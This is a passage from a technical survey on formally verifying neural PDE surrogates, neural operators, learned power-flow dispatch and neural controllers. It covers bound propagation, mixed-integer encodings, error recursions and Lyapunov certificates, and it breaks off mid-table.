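A proof does not always need the network's numerical output. A PINN found a profile for the Euler equations with a boundary, and Chen and Hou proved that a singularity of this type occurs. But their proof used a profile they computed separately with classical methods, so it does not certify the network's output.

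## Learned simulators and neural operators

A PINN covers only one initial state. A neural operator takes the initial state as input, for example the velocity at every point of a channel, so one trained network can handle many initial states. This makes it a more practical replacement for a simulator, but also harder to verify. A region guarantee for the Burgers PINN covers a range of values for two inputs, x and t, whereas a guarantee for a neural operator has to cover every function in some set, and no finite list of numbers can describe an arbitrary function.

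The Fourier neural operator (FNO) is a common design. Each of its layers turns a function z into

new z(x) = σ(W·z(x) + b + ∫ κ(x − y)·z(y) dy)

where σ is an activation such as ReLU or tanh, W and b hold learned weights, and the learned function κ decides how much the input at y affects the output at x. To compute the integral, the program splits z into waves, multiplies the longest ones by learned numbers, discards the rest and adds the results back together.

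### Fixing a grid

The simplest way to make the problem finite is to fix a grid, so that the input is one number per grid point. Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026), in *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*, point out that the Fourier step is then multiplication by a fixed matrix, so a Fourier neural operator (FNO) with ReLU activations becomes an ordinary ReLU network. They translated ten very small FNOs into constraints for Z3, a general-purpose solver.

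These networks have 85 to 117 parameters and grids of 8 to 32 points. They predict the concentration of a substance that drifts, spreads and decays around a ring. The input set contains all concentrations between 0 and 5 that differ by at most 15/N between neighbouring points, where N is the number of points. Baheri and Laguna Peralta checked two properties of the real equation:

- The average concentration never rises. They allowed a rise of 0.05, but Z3 found counterexamples for all ten networks, with rises of 0.12 to 0.64.
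- The concentration never becomes negative. For inputs of at least 0.1 everywhere, Z3 proved this for two networks, refuted it for five and ran out of time on three.

Both proofs concern networks without ReLU units, which are linear, so a linear program would have been enough to prove them. A gradient search found negative concentrations in all four networks with ReLU units, including the three on which Z3 ran out of time. None of the claims about nonlinear networks was true, so the experiment can't show how hard a true one would be to prove. It is also weak evidence of how well FNOs usually conserve mass, because training adjusted only the output layer and left the hidden layers random.

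Baheri and Laguna Peralta say that their method does not scale. An FNO with 128 grid points and 32 channels would need 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. They suggest passing the translated network to a specialised verifier such as α,β-CROWN.

### What a proof on one grid leaves out

Verification on a grid also misses whatever the input does between grid points. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* gives a counterexample on the interval from 0 to 1 with eight grid points. The input is sin(2πx), and the perturbation is 0.1 × (1 − cos(16πx)), which is zero at all eight points but reaches 0.2 between them. The operator keeps the average of its input, halves the longest wave and discards the others. The perturbation has an average of 0.1, so it raises the true output by 0.1 everywhere. The two inputs are identical on the grid, so a verifier reports no change.

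With 16 grid points, the same weights do register the rise of 0.1. People often train an FNO on a coarse grid and run it on a finer one, where the proof for the coarse grid no longer applies.

The paper therefore verifies the operator on functions, with a true integral in each layer. It limits the inputs to functions that stay between two given curves and whose slope never exceeds a bound M. The values of such a function at nodes a distance h apart determine it everywhere to within M × h. The hidden perturbation in the counterexample has a slope of up to 5. With a slope limit of 0.1, it could rise by at most 0.00625 between the grid points.

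The smoothness limit has to come from knowledge of the physical input. When measurements are available only at separate points, someone must choose a function that passes through them, and the certificate applies to that function.

### Enclosing whole functions

The verifier in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* lays down its own fine grid, with about a million nodes in the one-dimensional robustness tests. This grid serves only the proof and doesn't change the operator. For each hidden function, the verifier stores an interval for the value at every node and an interval for the slope on every cell between nodes. It passes these through the network as follows:

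1. For weighted sums and activations, it uses ordinary interval arithmetic, with the chain rule for the slopes.
2. For the upper limit of an integral, it uses the upper limit of z where κ is positive and the lower limit where κ is negative, and adds up the contributions of the cells.
3. It widens the result to cover the error of replacing an integral by a sum. On a cell of width h where the integrand's slope is at most S, that error is at most about 0.13 × S × h².
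4. After the last layer, it uses the slope limits to extend the bounds to every point between the nodes.

A version of CROWN for functions gives tighter bounds, but its computation grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, which rules it out for two-dimensional networks. For those, the paper uses a refined interval method that tracks how one shared input perturbation affects the whole output.

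In the robustness tests, the input could vary by 0.001 in either direction around a fixed function. The verifier bounded how much the output could vary at any one place:

| Equation | Method | Certified variation | Variation actually found | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisson, 1D | Intervals | 0.0054 | 0.000096 | 0.6 s |
| Poisson, 1D | CROWN | 0.00047 | 0.000096 | 31 min |
| Helmholtz, 1D | CROWN | 0.137 | 0.0997 | 4 min |
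| Poisson, 2D | Refined intervals | 0.00046 | 0.000062 | 10 s |
| Burgers, space and time | Refined intervals | 0.025 | 0.0051 | 2 min |

The Helmholtz equation describes standing waves, and the test is deliberately set close to a resonance that amplifies one particular wave 50 times. An input that varies by 0.002 in total should produce an output that varies by 0.1, and the network reproduces this almost exactly. The refinements matter a great deal in two dimensions. Without them, the certified variation for the 2D Poisson network was 0.127, about 2,000 times the variation found by searching.

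These networks have only one or two Fourier layers. When the input is uncertain, the bounds loosen exponentially with depth, so the paper does not attempt such proofs for deeper networks.

With a fixed input, the method works on much larger models. The largest is a weather model with 572.5 million parameters, a version of the FNO for the sphere. For one recorded state of the atmosphere in July 2023, the verifier found that the model's six-hour forecast temperature stays below 47.240°C everywhere in a box around California. The calculation took 3.64 hours on one graphics processor. The highest forecast at the model's grid points was 47.194°C, so the result rules out a peak between grid points more than 0.05°C higher.

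That is about four times as many parameters as VGGNet-16, the largest image classifier mentioned earlier. But the input has no uncertainty, so the calculation is closer to a very careful evaluation of the network than to a search over possible inputs. The bounds also apply only to the network's forecast and don't show how close it is to the actual temperature in California.

### Loose limits on the solution error

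For a fixed input and a known equation, the verifier can also bound the residual and apply a transfer rule, as for a PINN. The residual bounds are tight, but most of the resulting limits on the solution error are too loose to use. In this table, the last column follows from the test inputs:

| Equation | Certified limit on the error | Reference error | Size of the true solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
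| Poisson, 1D | 0.016 | 0.0031 | 0.032 |
| Helmholtz, 1D | 18 | 0.0007 | 0.0027 |
| Poisson, 2D | 0.37 | 0.0049 | 0.051 |
| Burgers (L² norm) | 1.02 | 0.0024 | at most 0.79 |

In the last three rows, the limit exceeds the size of the solution, so a network that always returned zero would have a better guarantee.

*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* attributes its loose error bounds to the stability estimates, which assume the worst case. This explanation is fair for the Helmholtz equation, where the estimate has to assume that the whole residual consists of the resonating wave. It is less convincing for the 2D Poisson equation, where even the best possible stability constant would only lower the bound from 0.37 to about 0.22. The main problem there is the network's residual, which reaches 2.9 although the right-hand side of the equation never exceeds about 1.1. The network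 learned the solution's values well but its second derivatives badly. Measuring the residual differently, for example in the weaker norm of Ernst and colleagues, might help, as might penalising the residual more heavily during training.

### Errors over repeated steps

Suppose that a learned simulator runs on its own output. Let Φ be the true step and G the network's step. The true states follow u(n+1) = Φ(u(n)), the network's states follow v(n+1) = G(v(n)), and e(n) is the distance between them. Comparing both new states with Φ(v(n)) gives

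e(n+1) ≤ |G(v(n)) − Φ(v(n))| + |Φ(v(n)) − Φ(u(n))| ≤ d + L·e(n)

Here d bounds the network's error in a single step, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the true step, which limits how far the step can push two states apart. If the network starts from the correct state, then after n steps

e(n) ≤ d × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = d × (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

With d = 0.001 and 100 steps, the limit is 2.6 for L = 1.05, 0.1 for L = 1 and 0.02 for L = 0.95. For L = 0.95, the limit stays at 0.02 however long the simulation runs, because each step shrinks old errors as fast as the network adds new ones.

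The bound d has to hold at the states the network reaches, which may lie outside its test set, as happened in the climate simulations of Sarauer and colleagues. One solution is to choose a margin around the true states, certify d for every state within it, and then check that the formula's bound on e(n) never exceeds the margin. With d = 0.001 and L = 0.95, a margin of 0.02 is enough for any number of steps.

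The Burgers limit of 1.02 comes from the same kind of recursion. That network predicts the whole period at once, but *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* divides the period into 1,024 short intervals and computes a growth rate for each. Combined, these rates allow an initial error to grow about 105-fold, compared with about 15,000-fold if the worst rate were used throughout. Even with the smaller factor, the certified initial error of 0.0023 alone contributes 0.24 to the final limit.

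### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, L exceeds 1 on average, so the limit grows exponentially. The paper tests this on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos in space and time, using an FNO applied repeatedly to its own output for 25 steps. The certified residual stays below 10 for the first eight steps but jumps to about 100,000 by the eleventh. The certified upper and lower limits remain close together throughout, so the jump is a real failure of the network, not the result of a loose bound.

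The certificate is therefore good at detecting when the simulation has broken down. It can't establish how accurate the first eight steps were, because the stability estimate for that period multiplies errors by at least e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, although the true growth may be much slower.

For long simulations of chaos, averages may be the only sensible thing to certify. But a small error in each step does not guarantee a small error in an average. For example, if a rule repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, the long-run average is 1/2 for almost every starting number. A computer that stores 53 binary digits after the point performs each doubling exactly, but every step shifts one digit out, so after 53 steps the number is zero and stays there. The long-run average is then 0, although the only error was the initial rounding. A proof about averages would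 need a theorem that small changes in the steps barely change the system's statistics, and such theorems are much harder to find than Lipschitz constants.

### Conservation laws built into the network

Some physical properties can hold at every step, however chaotic the system is and however bad the network, if the last layer enforces them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Correction for Ensuring Conservation Laws in Neural Operators*, do this for total mass. Suppose the network predicts amounts U₁, …, U_N in the cells of a grid, with total M, and the correct total is m. The correction layer returns

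new Uᵢ = Uᵢ + (m − M) × Aᵢ

where the shares Aᵢ add up to 1. The new total is M + (m − M) = m, whatever the network predicted. An older method gives every cell an equal share, while this one learns where to put the missing mass.

For a conserved sum of squares, such as the total probability in quantum mechanics, the layer rescales the output to the correct size and then reflects it in a direction determined by the network. The reflection leaves the size unchanged. The published formula adds a small constant to its denominators to avoid division by zero, so conservation is very slightly inexact in this case.

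In a test on a mass-conserving version of the Allen-Cahn equation, an ordinary FNO had a conservation error of 46.7, summed over the grid, and a relative prediction error of 2.0%. A penalty during training lowered the conservation error only to 41.7. With the correction layer, the conservation error was zero to machine precision and the prediction error fell to 1.65%.

Liu and colleagues also compare their layer with projection, which moves the prediction to the nearest field with the correct total. Projection gave a prediction error of 99.7% on this problem. This is surprising because, if the true field has the correct total, projection cannot move the prediction further from it, by Pythagoras' theorem. Liu and colleagues applied the projection during training as well, so the training probably failed. The result is therefore weak evidence against projecting the output of a network that has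 already been trained.

The correction layer needs little computation, only one sum over the grid and a small extra network for the shares, but it handles just one linear or quadratic law at a time. Fixing one property can also break another. If the network predicts too much mass, for example, the layer may remove 0.2 from a cell that contains only 0.1, leaving negative mass. A field with the correct total can also be wrong in every cell. On the compressible Navier-Stokes equations, the corrected FNO conserved mass exactly but still had a prediction error of 13%. *An Exterior-Embedding Neural Operator Framework for Preserving Conservation Laws* (2025) likewise adjusts a network's output to match conserved quantities computed from its input.

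### A network for the first guess

Using a network only to assist a classical solver can give a stronger guarantee. Discretizing a linear differential equation on a grid produces a system Au = b, often with hundreds of thousands of unknowns. The conjugate gradient method starts from a guess, usually zero, and improves it until b − Au is below a chosen tolerance. *NOWS* (Eshaghi, Anitescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural operator to supply the initial guess and leaves the rest of the solver unchanged. A bad guess makes the solver take longer, but it must still meet the same tolerance before it stops.

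For Poisson's equation on a 512 × 512 grid, the solver took 5,811 seconds from a zero guess and 3,963 seconds, or 32% less, from the network's guess. Of that, the network took 2.6 seconds. Replacing its unchecked answers with converged ones took about 1,500 times as long as producing them. Computing the residual b − Au once is quick, and almost all of the solver's time goes into correcting the answer.

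The saving is limited. If each iteration shrinks the error by a similar factor, an initial guess accurate to 1% saves about two fifths of the iterations needed to reach a tolerance of 0.00001. Eshaghi and colleagues also find that the relative saving tends to shrink as the tolerance gets stricter.

Training for this grid took 7.4 hours, including data preparation, and the paper estimates that the time saved makes up for this after 14 solves. The solve times seem far too long for one system of this size, so they are probably totals for a batch of test problems; the test set contained 2,000 problems. If so, the estimate means 14 batches. A network trained on a coarser grid takes less computation to train and can supply guesses for the finer grid.

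Plain conjugate gradients are also a weak baseline for Poisson's equation. Multigrid methods, which combine coarse and fine grids, are usually much faster, but Eshaghi and colleagues leave a comparison with them to future work. The largest saving they reported was 87%, for a plate with irregular holes, but generating the training data took 50 hours.

In a simulation of rising smoke, the network estimated the pressure at every time step and cut the running time by about 70%. In the recursion above, d now depends on the solver's tolerance and the grid, not on the network. L is unchanged, so a chaotic flow is no easier to predict.

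For nonlinear equations, a bad initial guess can do more harm, because Newton's method may fail to converge or may converge to a different solution from the intended one. If the intended solution of x² = 2 is √2, for example, a guess of −1 leads to −√2, which also passes the residual test. *Spectrally Safe Neural Operator Warm-Starts for Large-Scale Newton Solvers* (2026) proves that Newton's method converges fast if the network's guess is close enough to the solution, but this condition has to be established for each problem.

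### A network inside each iteration

A network can also serve as a preconditioner, an approximate inverse of A that the solver applies at every iteration to choose a better correction. *When can a neural operator replace a coarse solve?* (2026) notes that the grid and the tolerance still determine the final accuracy. But the speed of convergence, and sometimes whether the method converges at all, depends on the network. *Solving Convolution-type Integral Equations using Preconditioned Neural Operators* (2026), for example, proves a convergence estimate only for networks that satisfy a stated condition. If a network violates it, the solver may run forever, though it won't accept an answer that misses the tolerance. A program can limit the number of iterations and then switch to a classical preconditioner.

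*Neural Preconditioning Operator for Efficient PDE Solves* (2025) reports that its solver reached a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ on a one-dimensional Poisson problem with 512 points in 184 iterations and 0.62 seconds. This was more than twice as fast as two classical iterative methods, Gauss-Seidel and successive over-relaxation. However, the safeguard requires running the network repeatedly instead of once. The comparison also favors the network, because direct elimination solves a one-dimensional system of this size with a few thousand arithmetic operations, which takes far less than a millisecond.

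*A Greedy PDE Router for Blending Neural Operators and Classical Methods* (2025) studies solvers that choose between a neural and a classical update at each step. Its guarantees are about the number of steps, but a neural step can take longer than a classical one, so fewer steps may not mean less running time.

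## Surrogates inside design and dispatch optimisation

A simulator computes how a given antenna, alloy or wing performs. Engineers often want to find the one that performs best, a task known as inverse design. A surrogate predicts a design's performance in a fraction of a second, so an optimiser can compare far more candidates than it could with the simulator.

The same search also tends to find the surrogate's mistakes. Suppose a surrogate scores a million candidate designs from 0 to 1 and is exact for all but 100 of them, which it overrates by 0.5. Its average error is 0.00005, and a test on 1,000 random designs would miss all 100 bad predictions about 90% of the time. But if the best design truly scores 0.8 and one of the overrated designs truly scores 0.35, the surrogate gives the worse design 0.85, and the optimiser ranks it above the best one. The "optimization illusion" in circuit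 design, mentioned earlier, is a failure of this kind.

### The 2e argument

A limit on the largest error does protect the search. Write f(x) for the simulator's score of a design x and g(x) for the surrogate's score, and suppose someone has proved that they differ by at most e for every design in the region. Let x̂ be the design with the highest surrogate score and x* the design with the highest simulator score. Then

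f(x̂) ≥ g(x̂) − e ≥ g(x*) − e ≥ f(x*) − 2e

The outer steps use the error limit, and the middle step holds because no design has a higher surrogate score than x̂. The chosen design's true score is therefore within 2e of the best possible, however many candidates the optimiser compares. The factor of 2 is unavoidable. If e is 0.03 and two designs truly score 0.80 and 0.74, the surrogate may score both at 0.77, and the optimiser may pick the second, which is 2e worse.

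The limit e must hold at x*, which is not known in advance, so in practice it must hold everywhere. The argument also requires x̂ to be the surrogate's global optimum, but a gradient search may stop at a local one. If an optimiser can prove that no design scores more than s above the one it returns on the surrogate, the guarantee becomes 2e + s.

Designs usually also have to meet limits, for example on stress. If the surrogate's stress prediction can be wrong by up to d, an engineer can lower the permitted stress by d, and every accepted design will then meet the original limit in the simulator. However, the search may reject the true optimum, so the 2e guarantee then holds only relative to designs whose true stress is at least 2d below the original limit.

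### Encoding a network as a mixed-integer program

For a ReLU network, a mixed-integer linear program can find the global optimum. Such a program maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Take a unit with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Its output y and a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

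If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. These are the two cases of ReLU, so the encoding is exact. The weighted sums between layers are already linear.

A solver can find the surrogate's global optimum by maximising the network's output over a design region. It can also find the worst-case violation of a safety limit by maximising the amount by which an output exceeds that limit. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that verification reduces to the same type of problem as design.

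The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose maximum is at least as high as the true one. It then fixes one a after another to 0 or 1. Throughout, it keeps the best input found so far and an upper limit on the objective over everything it has not ruled out. The difference between that input's objective value and the upper limit is the s in the guarantee above, so a search that stops early still gives a valid but weaker guarantee.

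Loose values of l and u slow this search. When a can be fractional, the highest output allowed is u(z − l)/(u − l), the same chord that CROWN uses. At z = 0 the actual output is 0, but the relaxed program allows 0.5 if l and u are −1 and 1, and 50 if they are −100 and 100. Upper limits this high rule out little, so the solver has to split many more cases.

In *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, Grimstad and Andersson (2019) compared ways to tighten the limits l and u on ten random networks with 50 hidden units each. The average distance between the limits was 3.66 with interval arithmetic, 1.94 with linear programs and 1.26 with mixed-integer programs, which take the most computation.

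The limits l and u must also hold for every input the solver may consider. *Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics* (2023) obtains them by passing a dataset through the network. If another input takes a unit outside the recorded range, no values of y and a satisfy the constraints, so the solver excludes that input without warning. The resulting plan may still be good enough for a robot, but it is no longer a proven global optimum.

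### An oil-production problem

Grimstad and Andersson use ten ReLU networks to approximate multiphase flow in pipes in an oil-production problem. An older approach interpolates between simulator runs on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three inputs. With ten intervals for each of seven inputs, the interpolation needs at least 15 billion linear pieces. The networks need only one binary variable per hidden unit. Even so, the solver found no feasible solution until the limits were tightened, after which it solved the problem to proven optimality in a practical time.

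That optimality holds for a problem made of ten networks. It would carry over to the flow model only if the networks' errors had a proven bound, which ordinary training and testing do not provide.

The open-source package OMLT (Ceccon, Jalving and colleagues, 2022) inserts trained neural networks and tree-based models into optimisation problems written in the modelling language Pyomo, so engineers no longer have to write such encodings by hand. This makes a global search over a surrogate much easier to set up, but it does not resolve the question of e.

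### Learned optimal power flow

Some of the most detailed evidence on worst cases comes from power grids. Optimal power flow is the problem of choosing each generator's output so that the grid meets demand at the lowest cost without overloading a generator or a line. Operators must solve it repeatedly as demand and renewable generation change, so researchers train neural networks to map demand directly to generator settings. The network replaces the optimiser, and the verifier searches for the demand at which the network's answer is worst.

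Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, studied the simplified "DC" version of the problem, in which the grid equations are linear. The mixed-integer program can therefore contain the grid as well as the network. They used seven test grids with 9 to 300 buses, the points where lines, loads and generators connect. Each network had three hidden layers of 50 units, and each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The violations in this table are the amounts by which a generator setting breaks its limits, in megawatts:

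| Buses | Total maximum load | Average on test set | Largest in 100,000 samples | Worst case from the solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 315 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 39 | 6,254 | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 |
| 57 | 1,251 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 |
| 118 | 4,242 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 |
| 162 | 7,239 | 9.11 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 |
| 300 | 23,526 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst-case violation is about 120 times the average and nearly a quarter of the total load. It is almost seven times the largest violation among 100,000 samples. The worst inputs lie on the boundary of the permitted range. Random samples probably miss them because the total of 99 independent loads is rarely far from 80% of its maximum, so the dataset contains hardly any cases in which most loads are high or low together.

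This also suggests a remedy, training the network on a wider range of demand than it will face. When Venzke and colleagues cut 8 percentage points from each end of every load's range, all the worst cases they examined on the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids fell below 20% of their original values.

The constraint violation calculations took about five minutes on average on a laptop, but one shortcut weakens the claim that the results are exact. To reduce the number of binary variables, Venzke and colleagues fixed every unit that was always on or always off in the dataset, more than half of the total. A unit that never switches in 100,000 samples may still switch for other inputs. Unless the tightened limits also ruled that out, the solver may have skipped some inputs, and the true worst case could be higher.

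### The worst-case cost of a learned dispatch

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, study neural networks with repair layers that clamp each generator setting to its permitted range and make total generation equal total demand. Overloaded lines add a penalty to the cost, so verification only has to determine how much more the network's dispatch can cost than the best one.

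The largest gap between the network's cost and the best possible cost is hard to compute because finding the best cost for each demand is itself an optimisation problem. Earlier work, including *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021), handled this by adding the conditions that an optimal dispatch must satisfy, which introduces many extra variables. Chen and colleagues let the solver choose both the demand and a second dispatch, and maximise the network's cost minus the cost of that dispatch. For any demand, this difference is largest when the second dispatch is the cheapest one, so the optimality conditions are unnecessary.

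With total demand varying by up to 5% either way, plus 5% for each load, the 300-bus problem took about three hours to solve. At 10% it was unsolved after six hours, as was every case on a 1,354-bus grid. For the largest grid and a range of 20%, the search found an extra cost of $0.58 million, and the upper limit on the worst case was $236 million. A gradient search found an extra cost of $0.57 million in 76 seconds. Without that result as a starting point, the solver reached only $0.36 million in six hours.

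A search that stops early can miss the worst case. On the 300-bus grid, the solver proved a worst extra cost of about $651,000 for the 5% range. Its unfinished search of the 10% range found only $597,000, even though that range contains all the same demands.

### Results for the full AC equations

Real grids carry alternating current, and the full "AC" equations contain products of voltages. Adding these equations to the program makes it far harder to solve. In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) cite an earlier attempt to find the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid, in which the solver had not finished after five hours.

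Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, turned to bound propagation instead, on grids of up to 793 buses. Their "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus, from which generator outputs and line currents follow by algebra. During training, CROWN computes an upper limit on the worst violation over the whole range of demand, and the optimiser tries to reduce it. Afterwards, α,β-CROWN tests one threshold after another to find the lowest limit it can prove in the time allowed. For generator power, in units of 100 MW (the usual base for these test grids), the results were:

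| Buses | Largest on test set, ordinary training | Largest on test set, with penalty | Proven limit, ordinary training | Proven limit, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 57 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.9 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 1.48 | 71.0 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 172 | 17.2 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

Giraud and colleagues describe this as a large reduction in worst-case violations, but the table directly shows only a reduction in the proven limit. The two 793-bus networks performed about equally badly on the test set. The ordinary network's true worst case could be anywhere between 0.75 and 3,820, and Giraud and colleagues attribute such large proven limits to loose bounds and short time limits. The penalty certainly makes a network easier to verify and may also make it safer, but these numbers can't show how much safer.

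The paper also says it verifies all operational constraints, which here means that it proves a limit on every kind of violation. Most of these limits are above zero. On the 793-bus grid, the voltage could be outside its permitted range by up to 0.35, on a scale where the normal value is about 1. The best result is for the 57-bus grid, where the predicted voltages do not overload a line for any demand in the range.

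Even that result concerns predicted voltages, which don't correspond exactly to the demand given to the network. At individual loads, the active power implied by the voltages differed from the demand by an average of 1.6% on the 57-bus grid and 15% on the 793-bus grid. The real grid would settle at somewhat different voltages, which the certificate doesn't cover.

Giraud and colleagues also tested a "power network", which predicts only generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional power-flow solver. Power then balances exactly, but bound propagation cannot pass through the solver's iterations, so the proof covers generator settings and not line flows. Running the solver also takes time, so the power networks were 40 to 140 times faster than full optimisation, while the voltage networks were 6,780 to 60,000 times faster.

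### Where e could come from

Proving e requires some mathematical information about the simulator. This is easiest when the simulator is itself a short formula. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis put the AC power-flow equations and a neural network that imitates them into one optimisation problem and maximise the difference between them, for grids of 14 to 200 buses. The exact problem is intractable, so they solve a relaxed version and tighten it step by step. Every step gives a valid upper limit on the error, often far below the limit from a leading commercial solver.

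Their e covers only the inputs the network predicts to be feasible. This is enough to check the design an optimiser selects, since it selects only from those inputs. But if the network wrongly classes the true optimum as infeasible, e doesn't cover it and the 2e argument fails.

Most simulators are long programs without a usable formula. If someone can prove a limit on how fast the simulator's output changes with the design, runs on a fine enough grid give a valid e, as with the 50 collocation points in the first section. A grid with ten values for each of six design parameters takes a million runs, or more than a century of one-hour runs done one at a time.

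When the surrogate returns a whole temperature or stress field, a certified residual and a stability constant could give e without any simulator runs. The certificate would have to cover the design parameters as well as position and time. The computation needed for the two-input certificates described earlier suggests that this is feasible only for very few parameters. Most design studies have an average error on held-out designs, which is not a substitute for e.

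### Simulating the winning design

The usual safeguard is to run the real simulator on the design that the surrogate ranks best. One run gives the simulator's prediction for that design, which would expose the overrated design in the opening example. This check needs no verifier and works for any surrogate.

Simulating the designs that the search finds does not show whether a better design exists. Engineers often add these simulated designs to the training data, retrain the surrogate and search again. This corrects the surrogate's predictions for designs it overrates, because the search keeps selecting them. A design that the surrogate badly underrates can stay hidden because the search does not select it for simulation.

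If e is a proven bound on the surrogate's error, the extra simulator run can tighten the guarantee on the chosen design x̂. No design can have a simulator score above g(x̂) + e, where g(x̂) is the surrogate's global maximum. If g(x̂) is 0.80 and e is 0.03, the best possible score is 0.83, and x̂ is guaranteed to be within 0.06 of the optimum before the run. If the simulator then returns 0.78 for x̂, the gap is at most 0.05. If it returns 0.83, x̂ is a proven optimum.

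A single run also covers only the design's exact dimensions, while manufactured parts vary slightly. A verifier can find the surrogate's lowest score over the tolerance range. Subtracting e, the bound on the surrogate's error relative to the simulator, gives a lower bound on the simulator's score over that range, though the simulator has its own errors.

For dispatch problems, a program can check how close each answer's cost is to the minimum without solving the problem again. Chen and colleagues point to networks that predict a solution of the dual problem, and this solution gives a provable lower limit on the cost of meeting a particular demand. If the proposed dispatch costs $100,000 and the lower limit is $99,500, the dispatch costs at most $500 more than the cheapest one. If the gap is too wide, the operator can use a classical solver. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies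 for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) applies this approach to large batches of dispatch problems. The check has to run for every new demand, but it doesn't require a worst-case proof about the network.

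## Stability and safety certificates for neural controllers

A grid operator has time to check a proposed dispatch before using it, but a drone's controller acts many times a second. An action that looks harmless can lead to a crash several seconds later, so limiting the controller's output isn't enough to prove that the drone is safe. The proof has to cover the closed loop of machine and controller, and hold for all future time.

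A certificate lets us prove that a neural controller is stable or safe without computing any trajectories. It is a function that gives every state a number, chosen to always change in a favourable direction as the machine moves. We can check this direction at each state from the equations of motion alone. Proving a property of endless trajectories therefore reduces to proving an inequality over a region of states, which a verifier can do.

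### Lyapunov functions

Suppose that the closed loop follows x′ = f(x) and should come to rest at x = 0. A Lyapunov function V for a region around 0 meets three conditions:

- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in the region.
- V′(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 at every other state in the region.

V′ is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory. The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves in roughly this way.

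Take a machine with one state variable, x′ = x³ + u, where u is the controller's action. Without control, any nonzero state runs away. The controller u = −x gives x′ = x³ − x, and with V = x²,

V′ = 2x(x³ − x) = −2x²(1 − x²)

For x between 0.1 and 0.9, x² lies between 0.01 and 0.81, and 1 − x² lies between 0.19 and 0.99. One interval evaluation therefore gives V′ ≤ −2 × 0.01 × 0.19 = −0.0038 for every state in that range, and the same bound holds for the negative states by symmetry. The true maximum of V′ is −0.0198, so the bound is loose, but only the sign matters for stability. A loose bound does give a poor estimate of speed, since this one guarantees only that x falls from 0.9 to 0.1 within 211 time units, when the actual time is about three.

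Beyond x = 1, V′ is positive and the state moves away from the target. The region of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to the target, is therefore −1 < x < 1.

### The target needs its own argument

V′ is zero at the target, x = 0, so no verifier can prove V′ < 0 on a box that contains that point. Removing the point doesn't help, because V′ is arbitrarily close to zero nearby and the proof fails if the verifier overestimates it even slightly. For example, if the program computes V′ as 2x⁴ − 2x², interval arithmetic on [0, h] gives an upper bound of 2h⁴, which is positive however small h is.

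Using the second derivative avoids this problem. On [−0.1, 0.1], the second derivative of V′ with respect to x is 24x² − 4, which is at most −3.76. V′ and its slope both vanish at 0, so V′ ≤ −1.88x², which is negative everywhere except at the target. The verifier only has to show that the second derivative, which is close to −4, is negative. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) uses a similar test in a small disc around the target and an ordinary check outside it. It first subtracts the network's value and slope at the target so that both vanish exactly there.

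Many papers instead leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, so their proofs show that the state gets close to the target but not that it converges to it.

### Regions that trajectories cannot leave

A falling V does not keep a trajectory inside the region where someone checked it. Consider a damped spring with position x₁ and velocity x₂:

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂

For a spring with position x₁ and velocity x₂, suppose the function V = 3x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂² has the time derivative V′ = −2x₁² − 2x₂², and a verifier has checked V′ only on the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1. If the spring is at position 1 and moving outwards at speed 1, it leaves the square immediately, even though V is decreasing. Here V also decreases outside the square, but a more complicated system might become unstable there.

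The proof therefore uses a level set, which contains all states with V ≤ c for some number c. If the level set fits inside the square, no trajectory can leave it, because V would have to rise above c and V is falling. Such a set is called forward invariant. For the spring, the largest level set that fits is V ≤ 5/3, an ellipse that covers about 59% of the square.

### Level sets in a verifier that accepts only boxes

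α,β-CROWN works on boxes, and a level set of a neural network can have almost any shape. Proving that V falls throughout a surrounding box is usually too much to ask. In their control tutorial, Li and colleagues instead turn the requirement into an either/or condition for every state in the box:

V′(x) < 0, or V(x) > c₂, or V(x) < c₁

The level set V ≤ c₂ is the region to certify, and V ≤ c₁ is a small set around the target. (The tutorial's version asks for V′ ≤ −κV with a positive κ, which also guarantees a rate of decay.) In the one-variable example, take the box from −1.2 to 1.2, with c₂ = 0.81 and c₁ = 0.01. V′ is positive near the ends of this box, but five pieces are enough for a proof:

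| Piece | Limits on V | Why it passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.05 to 0.05 | at most 0.0025 | V < 0.01 |
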